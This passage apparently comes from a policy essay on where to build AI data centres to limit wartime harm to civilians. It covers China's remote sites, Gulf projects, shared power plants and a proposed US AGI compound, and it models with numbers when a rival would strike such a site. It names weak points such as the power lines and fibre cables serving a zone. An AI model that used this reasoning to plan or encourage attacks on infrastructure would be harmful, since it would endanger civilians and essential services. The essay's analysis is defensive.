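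China has done more to move computing away from its crowded east. In 2021 its government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a programme that sends computing work from eastern cities to places with more land and electricity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes one of the sites, a 169-megawatt data centre in a county north-west of Beijing. The programme favours the county for its wind and solar power.

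Ulanqab shows why companies choose such sites. In Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, the manager of Alibaba's data centre there says that running one in the city saves 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year compared with a site of the same size elsewhere. Renewable sources provide 90 per cent of the Alibaba site's electricity, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The cool climate makes the chips cheaper to cool, and network delay is low because Beijing is only about 300 kilometres away.

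Planners in Zhongwei, further west, also start with the power supply. Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* explains that local grid capacity determines how large a new computing centre can be. None of these accounts mentions wartime safety as a reason for choosing a site. China seems to be accidentally getting some of the benefits of building far from cities.

China's remote data centres are not very dispersed. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports more than thirty in one high-tech zone in Ulanqab. They belong to different companies, but an attacker could disrupt many of them by hitting the power lines and fibre cables that serve the zone. Cheap electricity draws companies to the same few places, so spreading data centres out would probably cost much more than building them far from cities.

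China's sites are also much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will double to 351 megawatts by early 2028, still far below the largest American sites today. It has about 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 per cent of the computing capacity, because its Huawei chips do less computing with the same electricity. For now, China needs more sites and more power to match one American flagship site, which makes its AI sector somewhat harder to cripple with a few attacks.

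### Building in another country

American companies can also avoid building near American cities by building abroad, as several plan to do in the Gulf. A strike on a data centre in the Emirati desert would kill few Americans, so a rival might doubt that the United States would retaliate. Iran has already threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, though it did not carry out the threat.

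Brookings warns that the United States might have to promise to defend such sites if it came to depend on them. That promise would raise C again, but it could also draw the country into a regional war to defend a data centre. The host government could also use its control of the site as leverage. Brookings concludes that the decision to build abroad should depend on what work the site does and who the host is.

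### Power plants shared with towns

A data centre an hour's drive from the nearest city may still share a power plant with it, so an attack on the plant would also harm the city. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on AI data centres can cause failures to spread to other essential services.

Even a strike that hit only the data centre would disturb the grid. Power companies have to match supply to demand every second, and the strike would suddenly remove a site's demand of 1,000 megawatts. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own backup power, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Operators coped, but those running a smaller or already damaged grid might not.

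A remote site with its own power plant largely avoids this problem. Brookings reports that American developers are building such plants faster than developers in most other large economies, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. If governments want to protect civilians by building data centres far from cities, they should probably care at least as much about separate power supplies as about distance.

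If a data centre has its own power supply, a rival could cut off the project's power without blacking out a town. That would lower C further, so the objection about a lower threshold for attack applies here too.

### A compound in the desert

In November 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea, arguing that a government racing for superintelligence at a compound in the desert would alarm its rivals, who would be more likely to sabotage the project than to wait for it to succeed. The government also could not hide a data centre of that size.

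This warning is in some tension with their support for remote data centres. The Stratos Project and a secret government laboratory might look much the same from orbit. A site is alarming because of who runs it and for what purpose, and a photograph doesn't show either.

A rival would look for other signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. Chinese analysts might notice if leading AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to Nevada, or if a huge data centre opened with no customers.

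*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for a new data centre with security built in from the start, as part of an offensive intelligence campaign to disrupt similar projects in rival countries. The campaign would use the project's new AI capabilities as they became available. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to treat the data centre as a weapon, even if the people inside were mostly worried about spies.

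In the strike condition, a commercial site near a town might have s = 0.4, q = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 30. An attack would prevent an expected loss of 12, which is less than C, so a rival leaves the site alone. A secretive state compound in the desert might raise q to 0.8, because the rival sees little reason to build one except to seek dominance. The expected loss prevented would then be 32. If the lack of neighbours also lowers C to 15, attacking is clearly worthwhile.

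But C might not fall, because bombing a government facility is a more direct attack on the state than bombing a company's warehouse, and the staff might be soldiers. If this raised C to 40, the rival would hold back despite its fears. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger, and a rival that expected the compound to succeed soon might put L well above 100.

A single compound would be easier for inspectors to monitor than dozens of company sites, which is a real advantage. A government that only wanted a secure place for dangerous research could invite a rival's inspectors in before construction began and let them confirm that nobody was running a recursion. This would be hard at the site that *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes, because it would also be the headquarters of a campaign to sabotage laboratories in the inspectors' own country.
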